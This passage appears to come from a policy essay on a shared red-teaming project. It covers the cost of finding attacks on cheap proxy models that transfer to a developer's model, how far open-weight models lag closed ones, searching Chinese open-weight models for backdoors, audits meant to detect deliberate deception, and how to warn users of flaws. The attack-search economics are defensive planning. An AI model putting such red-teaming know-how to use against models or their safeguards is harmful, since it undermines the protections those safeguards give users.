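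Searching for attacks on E's model saves money only if enough of them also work on D's. Suppose an automated search needs 10,000 runs to find one working attack. That costs $5,000 on D's model at $0.50 a run, and $500 on E's if the project can run it for a tenth of the price. Checking each attack 100 times on D's model costs another $50. If half of the attacks from E's model also work on D's, each success costs $1,100. If only 11% do, the two methods cost the same. If none do, the project has spent the money without learning how to attack D's model, and it can't conclude that D's model is safe.

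There is less evidence about defenses. Resistance seems to depend on each developer's training recipe, so researchers can't assume that a defense that works on one developer's models will work on another's. They also can't assume this about white-box methods, which outsiders have mostly tested on open-weight models.

Even with a model's weights, a small group may not be able to run every experiment. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its misuse tests of gpt-oss rather than repeat them, because such tests need infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside the major developers.

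Open-weight models are also somewhat behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

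The cybersecurity figure is probably more relevant to a project that uses models to find flaws or write attacks. Neither figure measures how well a model resists attacks, and resistance correlated only weakly with capability in the Gray Swan contest.

The lag also grows while a study is under way. If researchers start with an open-weight model that is three months behind the best public one and spend six months building a defense, it will be nine months behind when they finish. They can switch to newer weights halfway, but then they have to repeat some measurements.

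Open-weight models are even further behind developers' internal models. Nardo guesses that internal models are three to six months ahead of public ones. If so, the best open-weight model is six to nine months behind internal models on general benchmarks and nine to 13 months behind in cybersecurity. These figures are rough sums of estimates from different sources, but they suggest that open-weight models are well suited to developing methods and don't reliably show what a developer's newest model can do.

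### Chinese developers

Chinese developers are in some ways the easiest to study and in others the hardest. Moonshot publishes the weights of the strongest open-weight model, so a project can examine its activations, retrain it and keep the same version indefinitely. To get that much access to the weights of a closed American model, the project would need an agreement with the developer, which it probably wouldn't get.

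But weights don't show what the developer trained the model on, and researchers get them only when the developer publishes them. A team looking for backdoors could search the model for hidden behavior but not the training data for planted examples. It also couldn't study internal models, and it could ask the engineers about anything odd only if it had contacts inside the company.

A full agreement with a Chinese developer would be difficult for both sides. American companies that accuse Chinese ones of copying their models won't want to share transcripts with them. US export rules could restrict what American researchers may tell a foreign company's engineers about controlled technology, and Chinese authorities might object to letting foreigners inspect a leading company. The strictest audits might eventually help with the lack of trust. Brundage and colleagues think that AAL-4, which aims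 to detect even deliberate deception, may be needed to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety, but audits at that level aren't feasible yet.

A more realistic start would be a limited membership, open to any developer on the same terms. Limited members would receive private results on their own models and the same flaw warnings as everyone else, but no transcripts or defenses from other companies. In return, they would name someone to receive reports and answer technical questions. A Chinese research institute could run the project's tests in China on Chinese companies' unreleased models and send back only the success rates. The project couldn't verify those rates at first, but it could repeat the tests once the companies released the weights and compare the results.

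Warnings also work differently for open-weight models. When a closed developer repairs its model, every customer gets the new version, but people who downloaded Moonshot's old weights keep the flaw until they replace them, and many may never hear about it. Thirty business days might be enough for Moonshot to publish a new version, but not for everyone to install it. The project should also warn the cloud companies and large users that run the model, and publish a filter or another temporary defense along with the flaw.
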